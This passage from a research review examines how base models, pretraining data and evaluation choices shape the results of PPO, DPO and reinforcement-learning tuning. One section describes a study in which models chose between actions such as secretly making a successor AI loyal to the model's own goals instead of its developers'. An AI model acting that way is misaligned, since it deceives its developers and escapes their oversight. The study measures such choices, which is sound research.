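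The reward model can also change whether PPO or DPO looks better. Tülu 3's own DPO version, which learned from the same preference data, scored 60.3 on the nine tasks. PPO roughly tied with it when using that data and a Tülu-based reward model, but scored 4 to 6 points lower with a Llama-based one. A poorly matched reward model can hurt PPO but not DPO, which doesn't use one. A study that moved both methods to a new starting model but kept the old reward model could therefore report that the new model favours DPO, when the reward model had caused PPO's lower score.

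Building a new reward model from each starting model, with the same preference data, avoids the mismatch. Malik and colleagues similarly advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. But reward models built this way will differ in accuracy and inherited preferences, so they won't all score responses by the same rule.

Training every starting model against every reward model separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of its match with the reward model. With a Llama and a Qwen version of each, that takes four runs per method. If the Llama model gains more than the Qwen model under both reward models, the starting model is the more likely explanation. If each gains more under the reward model from its own family, the match matters. When four runs are too expensive, repeating the comparison with one reward model from an unrelated family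 would at least show whether the starting models still rank in the same order.

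## What happens when pretraining is changed and the tuning recipe is not?

Changing the pretraining data can change how much a model gains from tuning and how it behaves afterward, although tuning sometimes shrinks or even reverses the original difference in behavior. In most of the studies below, researchers changed one main feature of pretraining and then tuned every model in the same way, or nearly so. These studies are the cleanest tests of whether the base model matters. Comparing Llama with Qwen can't show why they respond differently to the same recipe, because they differ in too many ways at once.

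The compute needed for pretraining limits what such studies can show. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained only one 6.9B model per condition because each took about 20,000 GPU-hours. This makes it hard to tell the effect of the data from chance variation between training runs.

### More mathematics or more parameters

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether to improve a base model before reinforcement learning with more maths and reasoning data or with a larger model. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, another 1B model with 10 billion extra tokens of maths and reasoning, and a 4B model on the original 50 billion. They then trained all three with GRPO on the same kind of maths problems, using a program to check the final answers.

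On MATH, the 4B model scored higher than the original 1B model both before and after GRPO, but its gain was no larger. The 1B model pretrained on extra mathematics gained substantially more than either. Measured roughly as parameters multiplied by tokens, pretraining compute rose by only 20% with the extra text but quadrupled with the larger model.

The extra text closely resembled the test, though. About 1.1 billion tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as programs. The result therefore supports adding text that resembles the target task, and may not hold for mathematics in general. Bansal and colleagues also did not train a model with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

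They also ran GRPO on checkpoints from throughout pretraining. On GSM8K, GRPO raised the score of a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO. But Mao and colleagues saw little benefit from training early checkpoints with correct rewards. The difference may come from the large share of mathematics in the 1B model's data, although the two studies also used different test problems.

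The 18% figure is favourable because Bansal and colleagues reported the runs that worked, and between 4 and 10 billion tokens some random seeds failed to improve. At 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one had almost identical rewards on the training problems, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the failure. On held-out problems, the failed run earned only the small reward for correct formatting.

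### Predicting the result before training

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. The MATH comparison included all three kinds of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues suggest using pass@k as a low-compute check on whether reinforcement learning is likely to work.

Pass@k is related to the final score, not the gain, so a developer could use it to help choose a starting model but not to predict how much training would add.

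Bansal and colleagues also tested whether larger groups of answers help a weak model. They trained an OLMo 2 1B model on problems it had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. The model learned more per problem from groups of 64 answers than from groups of 5, but both reached similar final accuracy, and the smaller groups used less compute. On these problems, a shortage of correct answers seems to have slowed training without lowering final accuracy. However, the test did not isolate problems that the model very rarely solves. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, even a group of five contains a correct answer about half the time.

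The apparent effect of reinforcement learning also depended on whether SFT came first. Starting from the base model, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In the researchers' example of GRPO after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had less to discover during GRPO. SFT also lowered average scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while GRPO alone left them almost unchanged. Researchers who started only from SFT models could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had narrowed the model's answers, when the earlier SFT was partly responsible.

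### Making Llama respond more like Qwen

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, changed the mid-training of an existing base model. They first ran the same GRPO recipe on the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Qwen improved substantially across their maths tests, while Llama improved little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's answers typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves until they reached the token limit.

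The researchers then trained the Llama model on 20 billion more tokens of mathematical web pages before running GRPO. GRPO produced large gains in the models trained on two carefully refined versions of the MegaMath collection, but only marginal gains and the same repetitive answers in the model trained on another collection, FineMath-4plus. Before GRPO, these models' scores had differed only slightly.

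A longer run gave a similar result. Checkpoints with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before GRPO, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. Test scores before tuning therefore didn't reflect some difference between the checkpoints that mattered for reinforcement learning.

For their final models, Wang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens of mid-training, then about 20 billion more with long worked solutions, short ones or a mixture. These are the scores of the 3B models before GRPO:

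| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Then long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Then short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| Then a mixture | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

The model with long solutions had the lowest average of the last three, but after GRPO it did best of them and about as well as Qwen2.5 3B. At 1B, however, the model with long solutions finished slightly behind the others.

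This seems to conflict with the finding that pass@k predicts the result, but the two comparisons covered different ranges of ability. Bansal and colleagues compared checkpoints from very early to late in pretraining, which differed greatly in ability. The last three models in the table are within four points of each other on average. Benchmarks are less reliable for comparing models this close, as Ahrabian and colleagues found when choosing base models for reward models.

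The *OctoThinker* results help explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. Llama's architecture and tokenizer stayed the same throughout, so neither prevents a 3B Llama model from matching Qwen in this kind of training, and changing the pretraining data can close the gap. Qwen's own pretraining data remain undisclosed, so the results do not show that it became easier to train for the same reason.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The tuning recipe did not stay completely fixed across experiments, because long solutions made GRPO unstable and Wang and colleagues changed the prompt and tried raising the limit on answer length in stages. The mid-training data also included reasoning written by stronger models and problems derived from GSM8K and MATH, so mid-training partly served the purpose of SFT.

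Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built a fully controlled setting to avoid the problem of undisclosed data. On hard problems unlike those in training, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% with the same compute. They also found that models could apply their reasoning in an uncommon context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context, which fits the theory of coverage.

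### Does longer pretraining make tuning harder?

More pretraining helped in all of these experiments, but it may eventually make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three tuning runs.

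The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning on Anthropic's HH dataset, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but when the changes to the weights were large enough, the damage eventually exceeded the benefit.

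These smaller experiments also avoided a possible flaw in the OLMo comparison. A model's learning rate falls during pretraining, so checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues let the learning rate fall to zero for every small model, and the effect remained.

It is unclear whether the effect occurs in larger models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If this ratio is what matters, a 7B model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, which is close, but the threshold may not scale in proportion to model size.

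This does not contradict the GRPO results on the 1B model, because that model had only 50 tokens per parameter at the end of pretraining. Springer and colleagues studied instruction tuning and left reinforcement learning for later work, so their result is a reason to test preference tuning on heavily pretrained models, but not direct evidence of what would happen.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied a different problem: how easily a tuned model returns to its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency *elasticity*. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. For a small amount of new training data, they derive

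$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Here D₁ is the pretraining data and D₂ the alignment data, γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each, and *l* is the amount of new data relative to D₂. Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, new training should worsen the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data.

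Ji and colleagues found that further fine-tuning made aligned behaviour decline quickly until the model was close to its pretrained state, and then more slowly. They report that this tendency grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. If that pattern continues, most controlled studies would understate how strongly the effects of pretraining persist in large models, because they use small ones.

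The two studies disagree on one point. Taken literally, the theory predicts that a larger pretraining dataset makes a model's fit to that data harder to disturb. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning disturbed the fit more when the dataset was larger. One possible reason is that the theory assumes the model learns all the data together, whereas in practice alignment comes after pretraining. The theory therefore does not include the order of training, which matters in the experiments on AI behaviour.

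### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on descriptions of AI systems affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens across pretraining and mid-training. One model was trained on ordinary data and another on the same kind of data with most discussion of AI removed. For other models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly.

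All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. In the test, each model read a scenario and chose between two actions. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Before tuning, the prompts included a statement that the model was an AI, so to match, the "after" figures are those with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

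| Change to the training data | Before tuning | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added in mid-training | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour added at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in mid-training | 67.2% | 46.8% |
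| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Most of the benefit of adding good examples throughout pretraining remained after tuning. The model trained with them scored 35.5 points lower than the ordinary model before tuning and 28.6 points lower afterwards (lower is better), so about 81% of the difference remained. That share depends on the prompt, and was 61% when the tuned models had no system prompt.

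The researchers had written the synthetic documents around these same scenarios, which makes the test easier, but they also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. On those, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 39.6% of the time before tuning and 38.8% afterwards. The model with good examples throughout chose it 5.9% of the time before tuning and 9.6% afterwards, so it had learned something broader than the right answers to particular scenarios.

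The timing of the documents mattered as well as their number. Half a billion tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining had a larger immediate effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout, but left the model slightly more misaligned after tuning. Theories based only on the amount of data, such as elasticity, would not predict such a large effect from the smaller set.

Bad examples had a less consistent effect. When they came at the very end, they made the model 28.8 points worse than the ordinary model before tuning but only 6.5 points worse afterwards. When they were present throughout, the model was 6.1 points worse before tuning and 14.2 points better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later tuning to target.

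That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it here is weak. The model's misalignment fell sharply early in mid-training, before SFT or DPO, even though the bad examples continued. The researchers had no clear explanation for this. The ordinary model also came from an earlier project's pretraining run and was the most likely to favour an answer because of the answer's position. The models with late additions started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the ordinary model, so comparisons between them are more reliable. In those comparisons, bad examples still did harm after tuning.

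The test measures which of two written options a model picks, and the model might act differently when given tools and a long task. The tuned model that had the good examples throughout also scored lower on seven ability benchmarks, averaging 45% compared with 49% for the ordinary model, although chance differences between pretraining runs may account for some of the gap.

### When toxic text makes a less toxic model

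Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, which reduces toxic output but also leaves the model less able to recognise toxicity. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed the most toxic 9% of the Pile, a public dataset. Toxic output fell by an average of 18% across their measures, while the ability to identify toxic text fell by only 1%.

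Later tuning can change that judgement. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained OLMo-1B models on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They trained two models for each mixture, on 20 to 26 billion tokens. They used public instruction datasets for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

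| Stage | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before tuning, the model with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts, but after DPO it was less toxic by 11 and 17 points. DPO had little effect on the clean model, so a study that used only clean pretraining data could have concluded that this recipe was a poor way to reduce toxicity.

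Increasing the toxic data from 10% to 15% left toxicity after DPO about the same, and increasing it to 20% raised toxicity. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best amount for their own models by experiment.

They attribute the improvement to a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Linear probes were about one percentage point better on average at recognising toxic text when pretraining had included 4chan. Another possibility is that tuning on polite answers moves the model away from 4chan's distinctive style. That would explain a large fall in toxicity, but not why the model ended up less toxic than one that had never trained on 4chan.

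Removing discussion of AI from pretraining made models less misaligned both before and after tuning, but removing toxic text made models more toxic after DPO. The results for the model trained on examples of bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining fit the toxicity finding, while those for the models given such examples late do not. Timing may explain part of this, since a model trained on bad examples early has more time to learn how they differ from good ones. The two studies also measured different kinds of behaviour, and neither study's tuning data targeted both kinds equally.

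The good documents about AI may have helped because they often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so the model learned about both choices. The model trained without AI discussion had little information about either.

### How heavy was the tuning?

How much of a pretraining difference survives could depend on how much tuning follows. Tice and colleagues used a substantial amount by the standards of public research. They had 270,000 preference pairs, about as many as Tülu 3 used for its 8B model, and took their SFT data from the OLMo 3 recipe. But they used no reinforcement learning, and their safety data mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests. Little of it dealt with deception or power-seeking, which their test measured. Tuning that targeted those behaviors might have removed more of the difference.

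On the same questions and with the same system prompt, the released models OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 13.6% and 13.0% of the time, close to the 12.4% of the model that had good examples throughout pretraining. Low misalignment on this test therefore doesn't require adding such examples. The OLMo models were tuned more heavily, but that may not be the reason for their low scores, because their pretraining was also different.

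Before tuning, the models differed on questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, but SFT and DPO removed most of that variation. The effects of pretraining may therefore persist for one kind of behaviour but not another, even in the same model.

The toxicity experiment used standard public data for tuning, but its base models had only 1 billion parameters and little pretraining. Released chat models start from much larger base models trained on hundreds of times as much text. The experiment shows that the ranking of two base models can reverse after tuning, but the best share of toxic data could be very different at that larger scale.

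The tuning algorithm could matter too. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when a model's values changed during SFT and preference tuning. Using a synthetic preference dataset in which they could control the values expressed, they found that different preference algorithms produced different values from the same data. The share that survived, 81% after DPO, could therefore be higher or lower after PPO.

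Training reward models on more preference data shrank some of the differences that came from pretraining. Tice and colleagues leave open whether further tuning would also shrink the differences between their models. Since they have released the models, other researchers could test this by tuning them further on safety data about deception and power-seeking, and measuring how the differences change as the amount of data grows.

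## How can alignment methods be compared across studies that used different base models?

Scores from two studies are comparable only if the researchers started from the same model and used the same evaluation, and they rarely do. Comparing gains instead of final scores doesn't fix this, because different teams have published very different scores for the same untuned model. It is safer to rerun the competing methods on several model families with one evaluation.

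### One problem or a whole dataset?

Directly comparing the results of two papers on RLVR misleadingly suggests that training on one problem works better than training on a whole dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single maths problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 37.6 points. Shao and colleagues trained a model on a full dataset with correct rewards, and its score rose by 29.1 points.

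But the studies differed in much more than the number of problems:

| | Wang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Training steps | Up to 2,000 | 300 |
| Answers per group | 8 | 16 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | None |
| Evaluation setup | Qwen2.5-Math's own | OpenRLHF's default |
| Untuned score | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Score after training | 73.6 | 78.5 |

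The 1.5B model started 13.4 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two gains are almost the same when measured by the share of errors removed, at 59% and 58%.

Each team also compared training on one problem with training on a full dataset, using its own model. Wang and colleagues' 1.5B model reached 73.6% with 1,209 problems, the same score as with one. Shao and colleagues' 7B model gained 26.0 points with one problem, 3.1 fewer than with the full dataset. Comparing across the two papers instead gives an estimated advantage of 8.5 points for using one problem.

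The October 2025 version of the one-problem paper also includes a control that rewarded the model for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. One-problem training beat this control by only 8.6 points on MATH-500, so a reward with no information about correctness produced the other 29.0 points of the gain.

### Were the untuned scores too low?

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including these two. They argue that most of the seven understated the untuned model's performance because they tested it poorly, which inflated the reported gain. In several cases, they say, the tuned model scored lower than the untuned model did in a better test.

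A second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the other five papers and the complaints:

- In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the researchers tested the untuned model with an answer format that it handled badly.
- In a paper on entropy minimisation and another on a method called VeriFree, they used too low a temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are.
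- In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the untuned scores were much lower than other people's measurements.

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues gave its untuned score on MATH-500 as 49.4. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reported 64.3 in a standardised evaluation, and two other teams reported 63.6 and 64.8. The table shows the gains measured from 64.3 instead.

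| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column is not a proper correction, because it takes the untuned score from one evaluation and the tuned scores from another. A reader discussing the critique on LessWrong pointed out that a better evaluation might add about 15 points to every model's score, tuned or not, and leave the original gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting all the models would be best, but said the papers' tuned models were not available as far as they knew. A follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, which includes Shao and colleagues, links to their models, so others may now be able to run that test.

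Other results suggest that the critique is at least partly right. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same evaluation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on three models that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The trained models gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points on MATH-500, much closer to 14.2 than to 29.1. The training recipes were different, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The problem also extends beyond the seven papers. Published MATH-500 scores for untuned Qwen2.5-7B include 4.8, 40.8, 41.6 and 64.6. The 40.8 comes from *Mirage or Method?*, in which Wu and colleagues raised the model's score to 57.5 by training it with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.6 without any training. The gain from random rewards on this test may therefore reflect better presentation of answers, although that would not explain Wu and colleagues' results on logic puzzles.

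### How the prompt changes an untuned score

Shao and colleagues tested untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts. Three came from earlier work, including the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used. One simply introduced each question as a maths problem. The last put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, before the question.

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers the checker could read |
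|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default prompt, which was a reasonable choice because Qwen's makers recommend it, even though it gave the lowest score. Switching to the prompt from *A Sober Look* raised the score by 12.2 points, so the prompt could account for most of the 14.9-point difference between the two teams' results.

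The share of readable answers explains only part of the difference in accuracy between prompts. The "Math Problem" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default but more correct ones. Assuming only readable answers could count as correct, 63% of the readable answers were right with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder text. Nobody has explained why meaningless text helps this model so much.

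To address doubts about prompts, Spurious Rewards repeated some of the training with different ones and reports that the main findings held. This supports the claim that spurious rewards can improve the model. It doesn't support the size of the original gains, because a model that rises from 68.8% to 78.5% gains 9.7 points, not 29.

Using the same prompt for every model would not make a comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, while earlier work suggests that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Software can also change a prompt without the user noticing. Qwen2.5-Math's template inserts a default system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's message) if the conversation has none, so two teams that both report using no system prompt could still give the model different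 text.

### Testing the same model twice

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's score can change from one test to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the models' answers. On the 2024 AIME, scores for a single model varied by up to 15 points.

In Hochlehnert and colleagues' main results, the standard deviation between runs was mostly 3 to 7 points on the AIME and below 2 points on MATH-500. If each AIME score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging ten runs of each model, the minimum they recommend for small tests, reduces that to about 2.2. More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the AIME having only 30 problems.

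Other details of the test also mattered:

- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.
- Using different evaluation software made no difference to one model's AIME score but changed another's from 22.2 to 17.7.
- Limiting the length of answers lowered scores, because the models ran out of space before they finished.

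When Hochlehnert and colleagues controlled these details, many published gains disappeared. They tested nine models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, was clearly better than the starting model across the tests. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement.

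Reinforcement learning did much better when it started from base models, as the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B show. Someone comparing a method tested on the distilled model with one tested on the base model could easily mistake the effect of the starting model for an effect of the method.

### Reusing published checkpoints

Retraining models with every competing method is expensive, so researchers often download models that an earlier team has already tuned. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConfPO*, which introduces a version of SimPO that trains only on the tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. They tested it on the four starting models that Meng and colleagues had used for SimPO.

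The ConfPO paper used Meng and colleagues' tuned models for eight competing methods and retrained SimPO with SimPO's published settings. For ConfPO, it searched three values of β and six of γ for each starting model, and the learning rate also varied between models.

Downloading the models avoided the need for 32 training runs and the searches for good settings. It also meant the same models could be tested again. Yoon and colleagues used a different AlpacaEval 2 judge, which they say agrees better with people. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% untuned and 28.5% after ORPO under the old judge, and 33.1% and 36.7% under the new one. The gain from ORPO changed by only about a point, but copying the old scores into a table of new ones would have put these models 7 or 8 points too low.

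The main risk is uneven tuning. ConfPO beat SimPO by 1.8, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.3 points on the four models, but ConfPO was tried with up to 18 combinations of β and γ for each model and SimPO with only one, the published settings. Those settings came from an earlier search that used the old judge and different computers.

Such small leads can result from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose all 18 combinations are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will then score about 1.8 points too high on average. This bias would be smaller if the errors were correlated, which is likely when every version answers the same questions. It would disappear if researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and reported results on another.

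Yoon and colleagues also ran a control that gives better evidence for their idea, training on the same proportion of tokens as ConfPO but choosing them at random. With the SFT versions of Mistral and Llama, the control scored 23.3% and 24.0%, compared with 28.9% and 28.3% for ConfPO and about 27% for SimPO. Choosing the less likely tokens therefore seems to matter, even if the advantage over SimPO is uncertain.

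Reusing checkpoints also ties new research to old starting models. Researchers testing a new method have a reason to use the same four, because the competing models already exist for them. If those four respond unusually to a method, every later paper that uses them will be misleading in the same way.

### More seeds or more models?

Suppose researchers want to know how much better method A is than method B in general, and can run each method only five times. They could use five seeds on one model, or one seed on each of five models. The second plan is much better if the gap between the methods varies a lot from model to model.

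Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap across models, and σ the standard deviation of the measured gap across seeds on one model. With *m* models and *k* seeds on each, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}}$$

Adding seeds reduces only the second term, while adding models reduces both. The table uses illustrative values of 4 points for τ and 1 point for σ.

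| Models | Seeds on each | Runs of each method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 |

Five seeds on one model would give a precise result for that model, with a standard error of 0.45 points. The standard error rises to 4.0 points if the researchers apply the result to models in general, because they have tested only one. The five-model plan is also imprecise, because with so few models a 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the average. An average advantage of 3 points could therefore be due to chance.

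Measured gaps between methods suggest that 4 points is a plausible value for τ, though the value depends on which methods are compared. In Yoon and colleagues' results, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.0, 0.9, 1.6 and 5.0 points on the four starting models, a standard deviation of 3.7. In Meng and colleagues' results for the same four models, the lead ranged only from 3.8 to 6.4 points, a standard deviation of at most 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of the four ranking methods that Haldar and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 9 points. These figures include some random error, and each comes from only four models.

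The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from the population of models that matter. Models from the same family are not independent, because they share much of their pretraining data, and Shao and colleagues found that they generally responded to rewards in similar ways. Testing five sizes of Qwen is therefore much less informative than testing models from five families. If the gaps on five related models have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.7, which is hardly better than testing one model.

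Different model families may also be less independent than they look, since their developers can train on the same public data or on answers from the same stronger model. Researchers tend to choose popular models that are easy to train, so their sample may not represent the models that developers will use next.

### A better design

These results suggest running every method on several starting models, with no more than one or two from each family. One seed per model is enough to estimate the average gap between methods, but two or three are better for checking whether the methods' ranking changes across models, because researchers can't tell a real reversal from an unlucky seed with only one run.

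Every pair of method and model should get the same amount of tuning. That means trying the same number of settings for each and choosing between them on questions that don't appear in the final test.

Researchers should report every starting model's score before tuning, using the same evaluation as for the tuned models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the sampling temperature separately for each model and keeping it fixed across tests. They also advise using the correct chat template, setting the output limit high enough for long answers, and accepting equivalent forms of the correct answer. Publishing the prompts and every model answer would let others find mistakes without repeating the experiment.

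*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds two checks. Researchers should give the tuned and untuned models the same budget for answering, such as the same number of attempts. They should also record how often each model declines to answer, because training can turn honest refusals into confident guesses, some of which will be right by luck.

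Studies should report results for each model as well as the average, so that developers can see whether a method's lead holds across models. An average lead of 4 points could mean that the method is 4 points better on every model, or that it is 14 points better on one and 1 point better or worse on the rest.

Training with random rewards as a control shows how much of the gain does not come from the information in the reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than training with random ones. This difference is the same whether the untuned model scored 49.4 or 64.3, but it does depend on how the two tuned models are evaluated. Results with random rewards also vary between runs, so the control needs several seeds.

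A random-reward control should use the same algorithm as the method under test. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a simple problem with two actions that were equally good on average. An older algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards the action the model was initially more likely to choose. A control run with REINFORCE could therefore miss a gain that GRPO produces from random rewards. For DPO, a similar control would swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs.

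At least one test should be newer than all the models' training data. In the Hochlehnert evaluation, a method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 7.3 points on the 2024 AIME but by only 0.1 on the 2025 AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this kind of pattern as overfitting. Contamination could also cause it. So could harder problems in 2025, since the untuned model scored 20.7% on the 2024 test and 8.7% on the 2025 test.

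A test that is too new to be in one model's training data may be in a later model's. The 2025 AIME came out after Qwen2.5, for example, but later models could have been trained on it. Generating fresh problems with a program, as Wu and colleagues did in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, avoids this, but the new problems should require the same skills as the old ones.

This design takes several times as much compute as a study of one model. Suppose a team compares four methods on five models, tries six settings for each method on each model, and repeats the best setting with two more seeds. That takes 160 runs, and a control with three seeds on each model brings the total to 175. The same study on one model takes 35. Ahrabian and colleagues' reward models took about 11 GPU-hours per run on a small dataset. At that rate, the full design would need about 2,000 GPU-hours and the single-model study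 about 400. Larger datasets or reinforcement learning would raise both figures.

A team that can't do this many runs should usually test fewer methods before it reduces the number of model families. Comparing two methods on five models in the same way would take 95 runs and still support a general conclusion about those two methods.

### When one model is enough

Some questions can be answered with a single base model. A developer who has already chosen a model only needs to know which method works best on it, so variation between models is irrelevant. That developer would do better to use the budget for more seeds and more careful tuning.

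An experiment on one model can also show that an effect is possible. One clear example was enough to show that random rewards can improve a language model, but finding out how common the effect is took experiments on other model families. A study of why a method works can begin with one model too, especially if the model's training data are public.

If every team in a field used the same base model, untuned score and evaluation, their results would be directly comparable, and nobody would need to rerun the competing methods. Qwen2.5 came close to being such a shared model, but teams didn't agree on its untuned score, and its unusual response to weak rewards affected many of their conclusions at once. A shared model is useful for comparing methods on that model, provided that researchers specify the model when they state the result.

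### What the results mean for unreleased models

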